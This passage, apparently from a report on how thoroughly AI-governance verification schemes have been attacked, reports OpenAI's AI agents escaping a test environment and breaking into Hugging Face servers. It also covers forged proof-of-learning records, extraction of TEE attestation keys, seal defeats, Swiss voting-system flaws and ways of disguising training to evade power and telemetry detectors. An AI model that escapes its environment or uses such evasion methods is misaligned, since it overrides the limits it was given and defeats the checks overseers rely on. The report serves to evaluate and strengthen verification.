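| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | about 1,000 steps | about 6,000 steps | about 17% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | about 1,500 steps | about 4,000 steps | about 38% |
| ImageNet (10 of its classes) | about 500 steps | about 18,000 steps | about 3% |

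The last column is an estimate that assumes forging time is proportional to the number of steps, as the formula for the attack's compute implies. Forging on the weakest of four chips was still faster than honest training on the strongest.

In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues agreed that proof-of-learning was broken but disputed the earlier evidence for it. They found that the Zhejiang attack worked only if the verifier compared checkpoints that were far apart and tolerated large differences between them. The verifier chooses those settings, so it could block the attack by being stricter. Their own forgery didn't need lenient settings and passed even when the verifier repeated every step. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, it took, by their accounting, about one three-hundredth of the computation of honest training.

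All seven designers of the original scheme co-wrote that paper with one other person, so it counts as developer red-teaming. After outsiders showed that the claim was wrong, the designers found an attack that needed far less computation than the outsiders' attack. They evidently had the skill to find it in 2021 but seem to have lacked a reason to keep looking.

Both forgeries exploited the tolerance. When the Zhejiang group repeated honest training on the 100-class images, the result missed the recorded checkpoint by up to a third of the distance between two separately trained models. A verifier has to accept errors that large from honest training, so it will also accept other errors of that size. If a recorded step is smaller than the tolerance, the verifier can't tell from the distance whether the step was correct. In the sampling formula from the first section, r is then zero, so more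 checking doesn't help.

Fang and colleagues also defeated the shortcut of repeating only the largest steps. Their verifier repeated five steps in every pass through the data, and they forged a record that made it pick five genuine steps each time and never check the invented ones. The shortcut relied on forgers being unable to influence which steps the verifier chose.

These results matter for treaty verification as well as ownership disputes. Baker and colleagues cite the 2021 scheme when they suggest that a verifier could repeat training between randomly chosen checkpoints. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar check in a data centre that both sides trust. Choosing at random removes the weakness of checking only the largest steps, but attackers could still exploit the tolerance for differences between the original and repeated training.

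To repair the check, Fang and colleagues proposed a tolerance that shrinks with the size of the step, which stopped every attack they knew of in their tests. They also wanted trainers to commit to their data in advance and timestamp the record. But they concluded that nobody could yet prove this kind of check secure, because researchers don't understand well enough how noise affects training.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removed the tolerance instead. The trainer computes with extra digits and records which way it rounded, so an auditor with a different chip can round the same way. Replays matched exactly across three types of NVIDIA chip, for models of up to 117 million parameters. A dishonest trainer would also supply the rounding record, so somebody should test how much the trainer could hide in it.

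*PoLO* (2025) drops replay. Each checkpoint carries a hidden mark derived from the previous one, and the paper argues that the known attacks fail because the verifier no longer repeats any training. That argument is fair for known attacks but doesn't rule out new ones. A valid chain of marks also doesn't show which data went into the model, which verifiers of a treaty might well need to know. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) aims only to make cheating unprofitable. This resembles the deterrence that suits a covert adversary, and it probably works better on a company that trains models for money than on a state seeking a military lead.

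*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) describes a system that fingerprints the model after every training step and replays a few steps chosen at random. It lengthened the training of a two-billion-parameter model by at most 19%, and it comes with a proof that limits the chance of successful cheating. The fast version relies on a scrambled program that runs on the trainer's own computer and helps to sign the record. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot copy, alter or imitate this program. That may be reasonable for their purpose of making published research easier to trust, but a state could take as long as it needed to reverse-engineer the program.

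No outside team appears to have published an attack on any of these repairs, as was true of the original scheme before the Zhejiang group examined it. Chang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet fixed the original scheme's weakness, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists a version that withstands attack among the field's unsolved problems. In 2026, Su and colleagues still got past the original scheme in their tests, even when the trainer kept evidence for every step.

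### Trusted execution environments

Another way to verify training is to run it inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and have the chip sign a statement about the result with a secret attestation key. Srivastava and colleagues warned in 2024 that a client who relies on this loses every guarantee if an attacker extracts the key from even one AI chip. In 2025, academic teams extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel and AMD servers.

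Besides attestation, chipmakers promise that a TEE keeps a program's memory encrypted, so that even the machine's administrator can't read it. Their security argument covers malicious software and a dishonest administrator at a keyboard, but it has never covered someone who attaches hardware to the machine, as Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) points out. Researchers have known about this gap since at least 2020, when *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* described an attack that leaked confidential data from two programs protected by Intel's SGX, an earlier kind of TEE, by observing the traffic between processor and memory.

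The 2025 attacks also target that traffic, while BadRAM (2024) tampers with the memory module. All four attacks needed only cheap equipment.

| Attack | Attackers | Equipment | What they defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | A team including KU Leuven | $10 | AMD's TEE protections |
| Battering RAM (2025) | KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham | $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with the older DDR4 memory |
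| WireTap (2025) | Georgia Tech and Purdue University | About $1,000 | Intel SGX, including its attestation key, on servers with DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Georgia Tech, Purdue and the firm Synkhronix | Under $1,000 | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including attestation keys, on servers with the newer DDR5 memory |

The attackers needed physical access to a server. TEE.fail also required control of the server's operating system and took three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). The WireTap team obtained a key within 45 minutes using a device it had built from second-hand electronics, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. These times are for prepared attacks and exclude the months of research that probably came first.

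An attacker who repeats a published attack of this kind on their own machine might score 7 to 10 points on the Common Criteria scale, which is near the bottom. This is a rough estimate, with 3 to 6 points for skill, 4 for equipment and none for time, knowledge or access.

A stolen attestation key does more damage than stolen data because whoever holds it can sign a false statement about what a machine is running, and the verifier will see a valid signature. SecurityWeek quotes the WireTap researchers as saying their key came from a machine "in fully trusted status", so the usual check that a machine is up to date would not have exposed them.

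The Hacker News (2025) reports that the TEE.fail team also used keys extracted from a server's main processor to compromise NVIDIA's confidential computing on AI chips, which let them run AI workloads with no TEE protection. A verifier that trusts an AI chip's attestation therefore also has to trust the server's main processor.

A defence that ignores physical access looks much better if such access requires an expensive laboratory, so the failure these attacks share is partly one of cost. TEE.fail also depended on a design choice. According to SC Media, the Intel and AMD chips encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data in the same place always looks the same when encrypted. Somebody who watches for long enough can recognise repeats.

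AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that the attack worked and states that AMD plans no countermeasure because physical attacks are outside its product's scope. SC Media reports that Intel plans none for TEE.fail either. Intel (2025) stressed in its response to the two earlier attacks that both teams had assumed an attacker with direct access to the hardware.

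This reply makes sense for an ordinary cloud customer. The cloud company guards its buildings, and attacking its own clients would probably ruin its business. AMD had also stated the exclusion in its technical documents, so nobody showed its claims to be false. Still, SecurityWeek describes these products as designed to protect data even from malicious insiders, and a buyer could easily assume that this includes insiders who physically tamper with the hardware.

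The makers' reply is much weaker under a treaty, because it excludes the attacker the verifier is worried about, a prover with physical control of the servers. The prover owns the building, employs the guards and administers the operating system. It can open any server unobserved, attach a device before the verifier's first visit, and practise on identical servers beforehand.

The prover may not need to tamper with a monitored server. If the verifier accepts any genuine key, a key taken from a machine in another city could sign statements about work that machine never ran. The verifier can reduce this risk by accepting only the keys of registered chips, but it would then need to know that nobody had tampered with those chips before or after registration.

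Repairs so far have not worked well. Intel and AMD issued software fixes after BadRAM, but within about a year the same researchers bypassed the improved defences with Battering RAM. KU Leuven describes the underlying hardware as still exposed. The WireTap researchers suggested several defences, including faster memory connections and non-deterministic encryption. TEE.fail then succeeded against DDR5, which is faster than the memory WireTap had attacked. Non-deterministic encryption seems more promising, but changing how a processor encrypts its memory usually requires a new processor. In 2026 Su and colleagues called hardware attestation an important but incomplete basis for trust.

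A verifier could instead try to make physical access detectable by locking the servers in a cabinet and sealing it, but the attestation would then be no more reliable than the seal.

### Tamper-indicating seals

Customs officers put seals on cargo, and nuclear inspectors put them on containers and equipment that they can't watch all the time. A seal's maker claims, in effect, that nobody can open and reclose the seal, or replace it, without leaving a sign that an inspector will notice.

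The case for a particular seal often rested on its materials, its price or its maker's confidence. *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals* (Johnston, 2006) warned that makers, sellers and users typically greatly overestimate how hard their seals are to defeat. Johnston led the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The team had by then been attacking seals for well over a decade. It had advised more than two dozen government agencies and companies, according to *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2005).

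Johnston and Garcia's *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, an early paper, covered 94 seal designs. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco's *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (2002) covered 198, and the total later reached 244, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals*. (The 2002 paper's official abstract calls all 198 additional to the earlier ones, which is hard to reconcile with the later total.) The 244 designs ranged from simple mechanical seals to electronic ones, and the most expensive cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest. More than half were in use for critical applications, and about 19% (roughly 46) played some part in nuclear safeguards.

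Los Alamos National Laboratory announced in a press release that the team had defeated every seal it examined. Defeats took four minutes on average, ranging from three seconds to two hours. In most cases the attackers opened the seal, closed it again and repaired any damage. Argonne's published figures are for a well-practised person working alone with low-tech methods, so the equipment presumably cost little.

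The researchers had expected expensive seals to take longer to defeat. On average, each extra dollar in price added less than one second to the defeat time, so a verifier that bought a $100 seal instead of a $1 seal would have gained less than two minutes.

The four minutes exclude the time spent finding and practising a method, but a state would have to do that only once for each type of seal. The result also depends on how closely an inspector examines the seal afterwards, since a quick look might miss damage that a laboratory would find. Johnston insisted that the best choice of seal depends on the adversary, the staff, their training and the container.

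Seals have failed mainly because people assumed that tampering leaves visible traces. An intruder with enough practice can remove the traces or avoid making them.

In *Nuclear Safeguards and Security*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues also called for better seals, more attention to insiders, and assessments by people who try to think like the adversary. The team invented four seals of its own, which Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Anti-Evidence Seals* describes as working on a completely new principle and avoiding the basic weaknesses of ordinary seals. Johnston himself wrote that no seal is undefeatable. The attackers were now designers, so outsiders need to test their claim as they would anyone else's.

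Most of these results are about twenty years old, and some newer seals may well be better. But a verifier shouldn't assume a seal is better just because it costs more or has a more complicated mechanism. If a seal is the only protection a server's memory has against the prover, the verifier needs recent evidence that skilled people have tried to defeat that particular seal and that its inspectors noticed the attempts.

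### How typical are these failures?

Two of the three histories are well known largely because the schemes failed. Breaking a scheme can make for a striking paper, but a researcher who spends six months on one and finds nothing may have little to submit. The same bias affects neighbouring fields. The attack on Fiat–Shamir and the flaws that outsiders found in a Swiss voting system attracted far more attention than an uneventful review would have. The histories of proof-of-learning and TEEs therefore show how a scheme can fail, but can't be used to estimate what share of schemes would.

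The seal studies are better evidence about frequency. The team examined a wide range of designs, many of them already in important use, and reported its results for the whole group. If the team defeated all 244 seals and they were a random sample, then by the rule from the section on measuring attacks, no more than about 1.2% of similar seals could withstand this team, with 95% confidence. But the sample wasn't random. Clients may have sent in seals that already worried them, and the team may have preferred designs it could easily buy. Even so, selection alone can't easily explain a complete failure across such a varied group.

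None of the complete schemes in these histories survived a serious attack by outsiders, but some of their parts did. The 2025 attacks on TEEs exploited the way the chips used AES, the cipher that encrypts the memory, but did not break AES itself, which cryptographers have attacked in public since the late 1990s. If long public testing works, we should perhaps expect the most heavily tested part to hold and the weakness to be in what surrounds it.

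Part of the original claim about proof-of-learning has also held up so far. The successful forgeries contained steps that no real training would have produced, and they passed because the verifier was too tolerant or checked the wrong steps. A more ambitious forger would construct a fully valid training history that ends at the stolen weights and takes less computation than the original. Zhang and colleagues first tried to reach those weights with a single altered batch of images, but they missed by more than the verifier would accept. Fang and colleagues think this attack failed because each image in that test has only 3,072 values to adjust, while the smaller of the models has about 270,000 weights.

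Fang and colleagues then tried other ways to produce a valid training history. They trained models that differed only in their random choices, and found that the weights of two such models were further from each other than either set was from all zeros (about 71 against 55 for the smaller model). A forger is therefore very unlikely to arrive at the stolen model by accident. They also looked for any single image that would move a forger's model closer to the stolen one if the model trained on it, and found none, either at the start or after 200 passes through the data. When they invented data for the purpose, moving closer to the stolen weights tended to set back ordinary training.

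This is encouraging for an owner whose model has been stolen, although most of the evidence comes from the scheme's own designers, who acknowledge that other attacks may exist. It helps a treaty verifier much less. Fang and colleagues attribute the forger's difficulty to not knowing details of the original run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. A prover that wants to hide part of its own training run already knows these details.

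## What makes a red team independent?

The Zhejiang group didn't need permission to attack proof-of-learning, because the design was public and the experiments ran on the group's own computers. A red team that wants to attack a verification scheme in a working data centre needs the owner's consent, a contract and probably the developer's help. Each of these can give the developer some influence over the result. According to Brundage and colleagues, AI companies typically negotiate a separate contract each time they show outsiders non-public information, and the public rarely sees the terms. The companies can also influence when the outsiders test, what they test and what they publish. Six questions can therefore help a reader judge how independent a red team was.

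| Question | What can go wrong if the developer decides |
|---|---|
| Who chooses the attackers? | It picks a team that is friendly or lacks the right skills |
| Who writes the test plan? | It leaves out the attack that worries it most |
| Who pays? | The team softens its findings to win the next contract |
| Who grants access? | It withholds the part that contains the flaw |
| Who decides what to publish? | Bad results appear late or never |
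| Who judges whether a fix works? | It blocks the one attack in the report and leaves the underlying flaw |

A team can be independent in one respect and not in another. University researchers with their own grant don't depend on the developer for money, but they may see only the documents it chooses to show them. A security firm paid by the developer may have the full design, freedom to plan its own tests and a contractual right to publish, and its report could well be better evidence. Control over publication probably matters most, because readers can take a narrow plan or poor access into account if the report describes them, but not if the report is never published.

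Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors of AI companies disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between audit work and industry, in either direction. They also recommend standard contract terms, to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. The audited company could correct factual errors in a draft report but not influence its conclusions. It should not be able to watch the tests, because it could then prepare for the next ones. Their scale of AI Assurance Levels requires someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit only at the third level and above.

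### Swiss Post's voting system

In early 2019, two groups looked for flaws in the same Swiss electronic voting system under very different conditions. Swiss Post, the national postal service, wanted to offer a new version of sVote, made by the software company Scytl, to all voters in any canton that chose it. Swiss law required such a system to have "complete verifiability", meaning that voters and auditors could detect altered votes as long as at least one server-side component followed the protocol. The system was therefore a kind of verification scheme, with whoever ran the servers as the prover.

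The voting system's servers shuffle the encrypted votes in turn before anyone decrypts them, so that nobody can link a vote to a voter. A dishonest server could replace votes during the shuffle, so each server must give a zero-knowledge proof that the votes coming out are the same ones that went in.

Swiss Post published the source code on 7 February and opened a replica of the system to a public intrusion test from 25 February to 24 March. Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague, who worked at a Canadian non-profit and at universities in Belgium and Australia, examined the code separately from the test. The official final report, the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Vote électronique* (2019), describes the conditions of the intrusion test.

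| | Public intrusion test | Examination of the code |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Anyone who registered; the governments hired a security company, SCRT, to recruit them | The three researchers chose themselves |
| Plan | Swiss Post set the rules, following requirements from the federal and cantonal governments | Their own |
| Money | The governments contributed 250,000 francs: 150,000 to Swiss Post, which offered that much in rewards, and 100,000 to SCRT | They declined any reward |
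| Access | The replica, over the internet, and the published code | Code and specification, from a copy circulating online |
| Publication | Participants accepted Swiss Post's code of conduct | No non-disclosure agreement; they agreed on timing with Swiss Post and the Chancellery |
| Judging the findings | SCRT and Swiss Post, under a committee of federal and cantonal officials | Anyone could check the false proofs they published |

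In the intrusion test, 3,186 people registered, and 80 of them submitted 173 reports. SCRT accepted 16, all for minor departures from good security practice, and Swiss Post paid 2,000 francs in total. Nobody broke into the system, altered a vote or found out how someone had voted.

On 12 March, while the test was still running, *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) showed that a server could alter votes and still produce a proof that passed verification. The flaw was in the commitments, which are meant to stop the server from changing numbers it chose earlier in the proof. In simplified form, a commitment to a number m is gᵐ × hʳ, where g and h are public and r is random. If the server knows a number x for which h = gˣ, the commitment equals g to the power m + xr, and many pairs of m and r give the same total. With x = 3, m = 5 and r = 2 give 11, but so do m = 2 and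 r = 3. The server can therefore commit to one number and later reveal any other.

Such an x is called a trapdoor. The code that Lewis (2019) showed in a later talk generated the public numbers by choosing a random exponent and raising g to it. Whoever ran that step could have kept the exponent, and auditors could not tell whether anyone had.

The three researchers and a fourth colleague reported more flaws in *How not to prove your election outcome* (Haines, Lewis and colleagues). One was a mistake in the system's use of the Fiat–Shamir method, in which a prover generates its own challenges by hashing. The hash has to cover the whole statement being proved, but sVote left part of it out, so a cheating prover could choose that part after computing the challenge. A malicious program on a voter's computer could submit a nonsense vote while the voter still received the confirmation codes she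 expected. The version that four cantons had been using since 2016 also contained one of the flaws. A separate report on the system's security described a decryption proof that seems to have been correct, but the specification and software used a different one.

Swiss Post answered in *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019) that the flaw in the older system would have produced invalid votes, which officials would have noticed on decryption, and that nobody had manipulated past elections. It withdrew the system from the vote of 19 May. Haines and colleagues report that no version was used in the federal elections that October either.

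More than a thousand people or teams logged in to the test and missed what three people found. Skill may be part of the reason, since the Chancellery thought that the participants were probably not all experts and included some interested citizens. But the test's conditions explain more. SCRT acknowledged that participants could not reach the back end directly, which left them very few ways to corrupt votes on the server, according to PortSwigger's *Researchers discovered 16 ‘minor’ vulnerabilities in controversial online voting system*. The rules also excluded attacks on the cantons' systems, the printers and voters' own devices. The test showed how well the system resisted strangers on the internet, but the shuffle proof was meant to guard against a dishonest operator. The Chancellery treated the flaws in the code as outside the scope of the test, so they did not affect its clean result.

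The Chancellery thinks publicity from the intrusion test probably drew more people to the code. By the end of March, Swiss Post had received 84 submissions about the code and accepted 28, including three critical ones.

Swiss Post's contract terms could have delayed publication of the trapdoor. Anyone who accepted its conditions for seeing the code promised not to publish a vulnerability until 45 days after the last exchange with the owners about it. Someone who found and reported the trapdoor on the day the code appeared would have had to keep quiet until 24 March, the last day of the intrusion test, and every further message would have restarted the 45 days. Swiss law already gave everyone the right to study the code and publish the results, and the Chancellery asked Swiss Post to revise its terms. Lewis and her colleagues signed nothing and contacted Swiss Post as a courtesy.

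### The rules Switzerland adopted afterwards

Before 2019, the cantons were responsible for having each system certified, and they or the operator hired the examiners, usually accredited bodies. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Redesign and relaunch of trials* (2020) concluded that these checks had missed the flaws and were not effective enough. The Chancellery had meanwhile commissioned its own review of the older system, and the reviewers, who included Pereira and Teague, found further vulnerabilities. Accepting the government's commission did not make them dependent on Swiss Post.

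The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Federal Chancellery Ordinance of 25 May 2022 on Electronic Voting* (2022) now requires that arrangement. The Chancellery commissions independent examiners for the cryptographic protocol, the software, the security of the infrastructure and operations, and the defences against intruders. The cantons must make sure that the examiners can see the system and the documents they need. The authorities must publish the results, except for material exempt under data protection law or similar laws. The federal government expected the first stage of the reform to have one-off costs of about 1.25 million francs, with the examinations among the main expenses.

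The new rules also protect people whom nobody hired, as the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Partial revision of the Ordinance on Political Rights* explains. Anyone can obtain the code and documents anonymously, ideally about six months before the system goes into use, and can quote and discuss them. The owner may ask people to report flaws immediately and keep them private for a limited time. But it can impose penalties only on those who use the code commercially or in a live voting system, so a researcher who publishes early has little to fear. (A treaty might need stricter secrecy about flaws.)

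Swiss Post now runs a permanent bug bounty for its voting system's code and documents, and a separate programme for attempts to break in over the internet. It offers up to 250,000 francs to anyone who manipulates votes undetected, five times the top reward in 2019 (Swiss Post, 2024).

The operator keeps some influence and may run the bounty itself. Swiss Post's *Results from the 2025 public intrusion test* (2025) describes a test in which Swiss Post and its partner YesWeHack decided together which of 26 reports to accept. Swiss Post paid out 500 euros. None of the reports concerned the cryptography or the source code, but this is weak evidence that the cryptography is now sound, because the only aim of such a test is to penetrate the infrastructure.

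The Chancellery's examiners also check repairs. According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Examination of the Swiss Internet voting system*, they did a full audit, then reviewed the initial findings and later changes, and eventually reassessed the infrastructure and organisation. In 2019, nobody had been assigned in advance to check repairs. Haines and colleagues noted that Swiss Post had fixed most of the problems they reported, but said they had not examined the fixes thoroughly.

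### When banks may test themselves

European financial law allows some testing by insiders. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025 (European Union, 2022). Selected firms must undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which a red team imitates the attackers most likely to target that firm, at least every three years, although supervisors can change the interval (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025).

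A firm may use its own staff as testers, but must use external testers for every third test. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank (ECB) classes as "significant", must use external testers every time. The ECB oversees these banks' tests and has adopted an existing European framework for them, TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming). A firm that uses internal testers must still get its intelligence about likely attackers from outside, according to DORA TLPT, an unofficial guide to the law. The supervisor must also check that the testers have enough resources and no conflict of interest.

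At the minimum frequency, nine years could pass between external tests of a smaller firm. Even the external testers are not fully independent, because the bank being tested hires them. The bank sends its supervisor a summary of the findings and its plans for repairs, so the supervisor can learn a good deal from a test that would not raise a scheme's public grade.

The compromise makes sense for banks. A bank that overlooks a security flaw may lose its own money, so its staff have a reason to look hard, and they know the systems well. In a treaty, the prover has the opposite incentive, because it could exploit a flaw that only its staff know about. A verifier could use the prover's tests as extra information but shouldn't count them towards a minimum number of tests.

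### The Lucid Computing testbed

In AI verification, Lucid Computing has tried to settle some of these conditions before testing begins. The testbed it announced in 2026 is due to run for 18 months at a government-funded research institute, on two servers with eight NVIDIA H100 chips each, while the institute's ordinary work continues. The company wants to verify three claims and has set acceptance targets, matched here to the claims they seem to fit best.

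| Claim | Evidence | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | An identity tied to the server's hardware | Detect any unauthorised move |
| How the chips are used | A signed list of jobs, compared with power and network readings | Estimate computation from power with at most 10% error; detect traffic above an approved limit |
| Which model is loaded | Attestation from TEEs | None specific to this claim |

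A fourth target applies to the whole system: Lucid must repair every vulnerability rated high or critical that the tests reveal.

A control board added to each server starts before the rest of the server, checks the server's firmware and signs the power readings. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) in the processors and AI chips attest to the software and the loaded model. A programmable network card restricts and measures traffic without keeping the contents. A separate computer compares this evidence with the list of jobs and issues a signed receipt.

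The institute's red team is to try replacing firmware, forging attestations, faking power readings, hiding network traffic and physically tampering with the equipment, among other attacks. The tampering would use the kind of physical access that AMD and Intel exclude from their threat models and that defeated their TEEs in 2025.

The targets are less demanding. An estimate within 10% shows accuracy on known workloads, but is little evidence of accuracy against a prover who shapes the workload to mislead the meter. A 10% error is fewer than two chips out of 16, but 10,000 out of 100,000. Lucid acknowledges that nobody has solved scaling from two servers to a large cluster, that the testbed can't detect undeclared chips elsewhere, and that the result will not be good enough for a treaty.

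The arrangement does well on two of the six questions: who writes the test plan and who decides what to publish. However, Lucid has published no results so far.

This description also comes from the builder. Amodo repeats the main points, but in an article that presents its own work alongside Lucid's, so the article isn't independent confirmation. Lucid has not named the institute. It writes that a competent team will have "been paid" to break the system, but does not say who pays, who picks the team's members, how much of the design the attackers will see, or how many hours they will have.

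The publication protocol is not public, so readers can't tell whether Lucid may delay a report or remove parts of it. Lucid will make the repairs, but it doesn't say whether the institute will attack the repaired version. Although Lucid does not review the plan, it has published the list of planned attacks. The two sides may have agreed on broad categories and left the details to the institute, which would be reasonable, but Lucid would then know roughly what to prepare for.

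The institute both runs the cluster and leads the attack on it, so it may also be reluctant to approve attacks that would interrupt its users' work. The published report should therefore list any attack that the team wanted to try but could not.

### Contact with the developer's staff

Even a red team with a good contract may depend on the developer's staff to explain the system and point out its weak spots. Those staff can be in an uncertain position, as a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows, though it arose from an incident investigation rather than a test of a verification scheme.

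In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and a detailed METR report followed in late August. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

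OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust. OpenAI did not give details of what the researchers had done.

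The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The three researchers fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety.

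Outsiders can't tell who is right, because they don't know what information was shared. OpenAI may have had a good reason. An evaluator who learns secrets through unofficial channels can leak them, and a company that can't control this will be slower to give evaluators access. But even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage staff from talking to evaluators, because other employees don't know what information was off limits either. An engineer who knows of a weakness in a network tap may decide that it is safer not to mention it. The red team's report would then contain a null result, with no sign that anyone had withheld information.

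At a 2024 workshop, the audit researcher Deb Raji listed the lack of protection against retaliation among the obstacles AI auditors face, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Several speakers called for legal protection for outside evaluators. The OpenAI case suggests that insiders who talk to those evaluators also need legal protection.

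A test agreement could name the staff who may speak to the red team, the subjects they may discuss and the channel they should use. It could also let the red team question them without a manager present. If the developer later alleges a breach, someone outside the company should decide whether one occurred. Such an agreement would be much harder to arrange under a treaty, because the staff who know most about the installation may work for the prover's government, which could treat the same conversations as espionage.

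## How thoroughly have today's AI verification schemes been attacked?

As of early December 2026, no independent red team appears to have published an attack on a complete AI verification scheme. Researchers have attacked some components, but mostly ones they designed themselves. The grades below are based on public evidence, so private tests by governments or companies could change some of them.

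| Mechanism | Strongest public evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Design papers with stated assumptions | Published security argument |
| Recomputation of inference | Designers simulated the theft of model weights | Developer red-teaming: slow leaks escaped |
| Recomputation of training | Outsiders forged training records | Independent red-teaming: original schemes broken |
| Memory tests | Calculations and speed measurements | Published security argument |
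| Activity readings from the chip itself | Designers tried 20 families of disguise | Developer red-teaming: the hardest disguise escaped more often than not |
| External power sensors | Designers tried several disguises | Developer red-teaming: some disguises sometimes escaped |
| TEEs | Outsiders extracted signing keys from servers | Independent red-teaming: broken by attackers with physical access |
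| Zero-knowledge proofs of AI computation | Mathematical proofs | Published security argument |
| Chip location checks | Reasoning from the speed of light | Published security argument |
| FlexHEG, a proposal for guarantees built into chips | Design reports | Published security argument |
| Inspectors and whistleblowers | Outlines of who would watch what | Published security argument |
| Whole system: MIRI's reference architecture | A working paper | Published security argument |
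| Whole system: Lucid Computing's testbed | A design and a list of planned attacks | No published analysis |

The mechanisms with the highest grade are the ones that attackers have broken, partly because they were the easiest to obtain. Anyone can buy a server with a TEE, and forging training records took only a published description and the attackers' own computers. Network taps made for a treaty are not yet for sale.

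### Hiding training from a detector

An agreement to slow AI development might let data centres run finished models (inference) but not train new ones. A dishonest prover would then try to disguise training as inference. Two studies in 2026 tested how well that works.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already report, such as power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Of those runs, 421 were disguised training. Over five rounds, they designed disguises to exploit their classifier's weaknesses, then retrained it to catch them. The 20 resulting families of disguise included slowing the chip down, mixing training with inference, imitating cryptocurrency mining, and splitting the work so that no single chip looked suspicious.

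To imitate a prover with a new trick, the researchers left each family out of the classifier's training in turn and then tested the classifier on it. Its average accuracy was 92.2%, or 95.2% without the attacks designed by examining the classifier. (The paper's headline figure of 98.2% is for kinds of work included in its training.) But a prover would choose the best disguise. Five of the 20 families brought accuracy below 90%, and the classifier caught the hardest only 43% of the time. That attack used knowledge of the classifier, which a prover would probably have under a treaty because both states would want to inspect the classifier before relying on it.

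The classifier also mistook about 3% of honest runs for training, so a single check of 100,000 honest chips would flag about 3,000 of them. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a verifier can move the threshold to reduce false alarms, but would then miss more training.

The study also assumes that the prover cannot alter the readings. Software under the owner's control currently reports them, so a dishonest owner could replay yesterday's readings while training today. Rahman and Tajdari say that new hardware protections would have to prevent this. Their results are therefore better evidence about a customer who rents chips from a cloud company than about a state that owns its chips.

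Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put the sensor outside the chip instead. They clamped a probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200 and measured the current 10 million times a second, for five seconds at a time. Each training step runs the model forwards, works backwards to find how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. Inference needs only the forward run. The update spends most of its time moving data rather than calculating, so the power dips briefly, and this dip was the clearest sign of training.

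On 930 ordinary recordings, the detector distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that were new to it. Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training on 17 models. The ranges here are 95% intervals for the share of disguised training that the detector caught.

| Disguise | Detector trained on ordinary work | Detector also trained on the other three disguises |
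|---|---|---|
| Splitting the update into small pieces | 100% | 100% |
| Slowing the work down | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing training with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Mixing LoRA training with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| The LoRA disguise, after adding a rule that looks for the power dip | 90–100% | 98–100% |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, so the update finishes sooner and leaves less of a trace. It was part of the disguise that worked best against Rahman and Tajdari. LoRA can change a model only in limited ways, so it is probably a poor method for building a new leading model, but it could be enough to adapt an existing one to a forbidden purpose.

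The result in the last row of the table has two limitations. Gargiulo and Kulp added the rule after seeing which disguise got through, and they report no attack designed to beat it. A prover who knew the rule would try to hide the dip. They also arranged the tests so that every recording of training contained at least one complete update. Real training runs may go longer than five seconds between updates, and the verifier would then need longer recordings.

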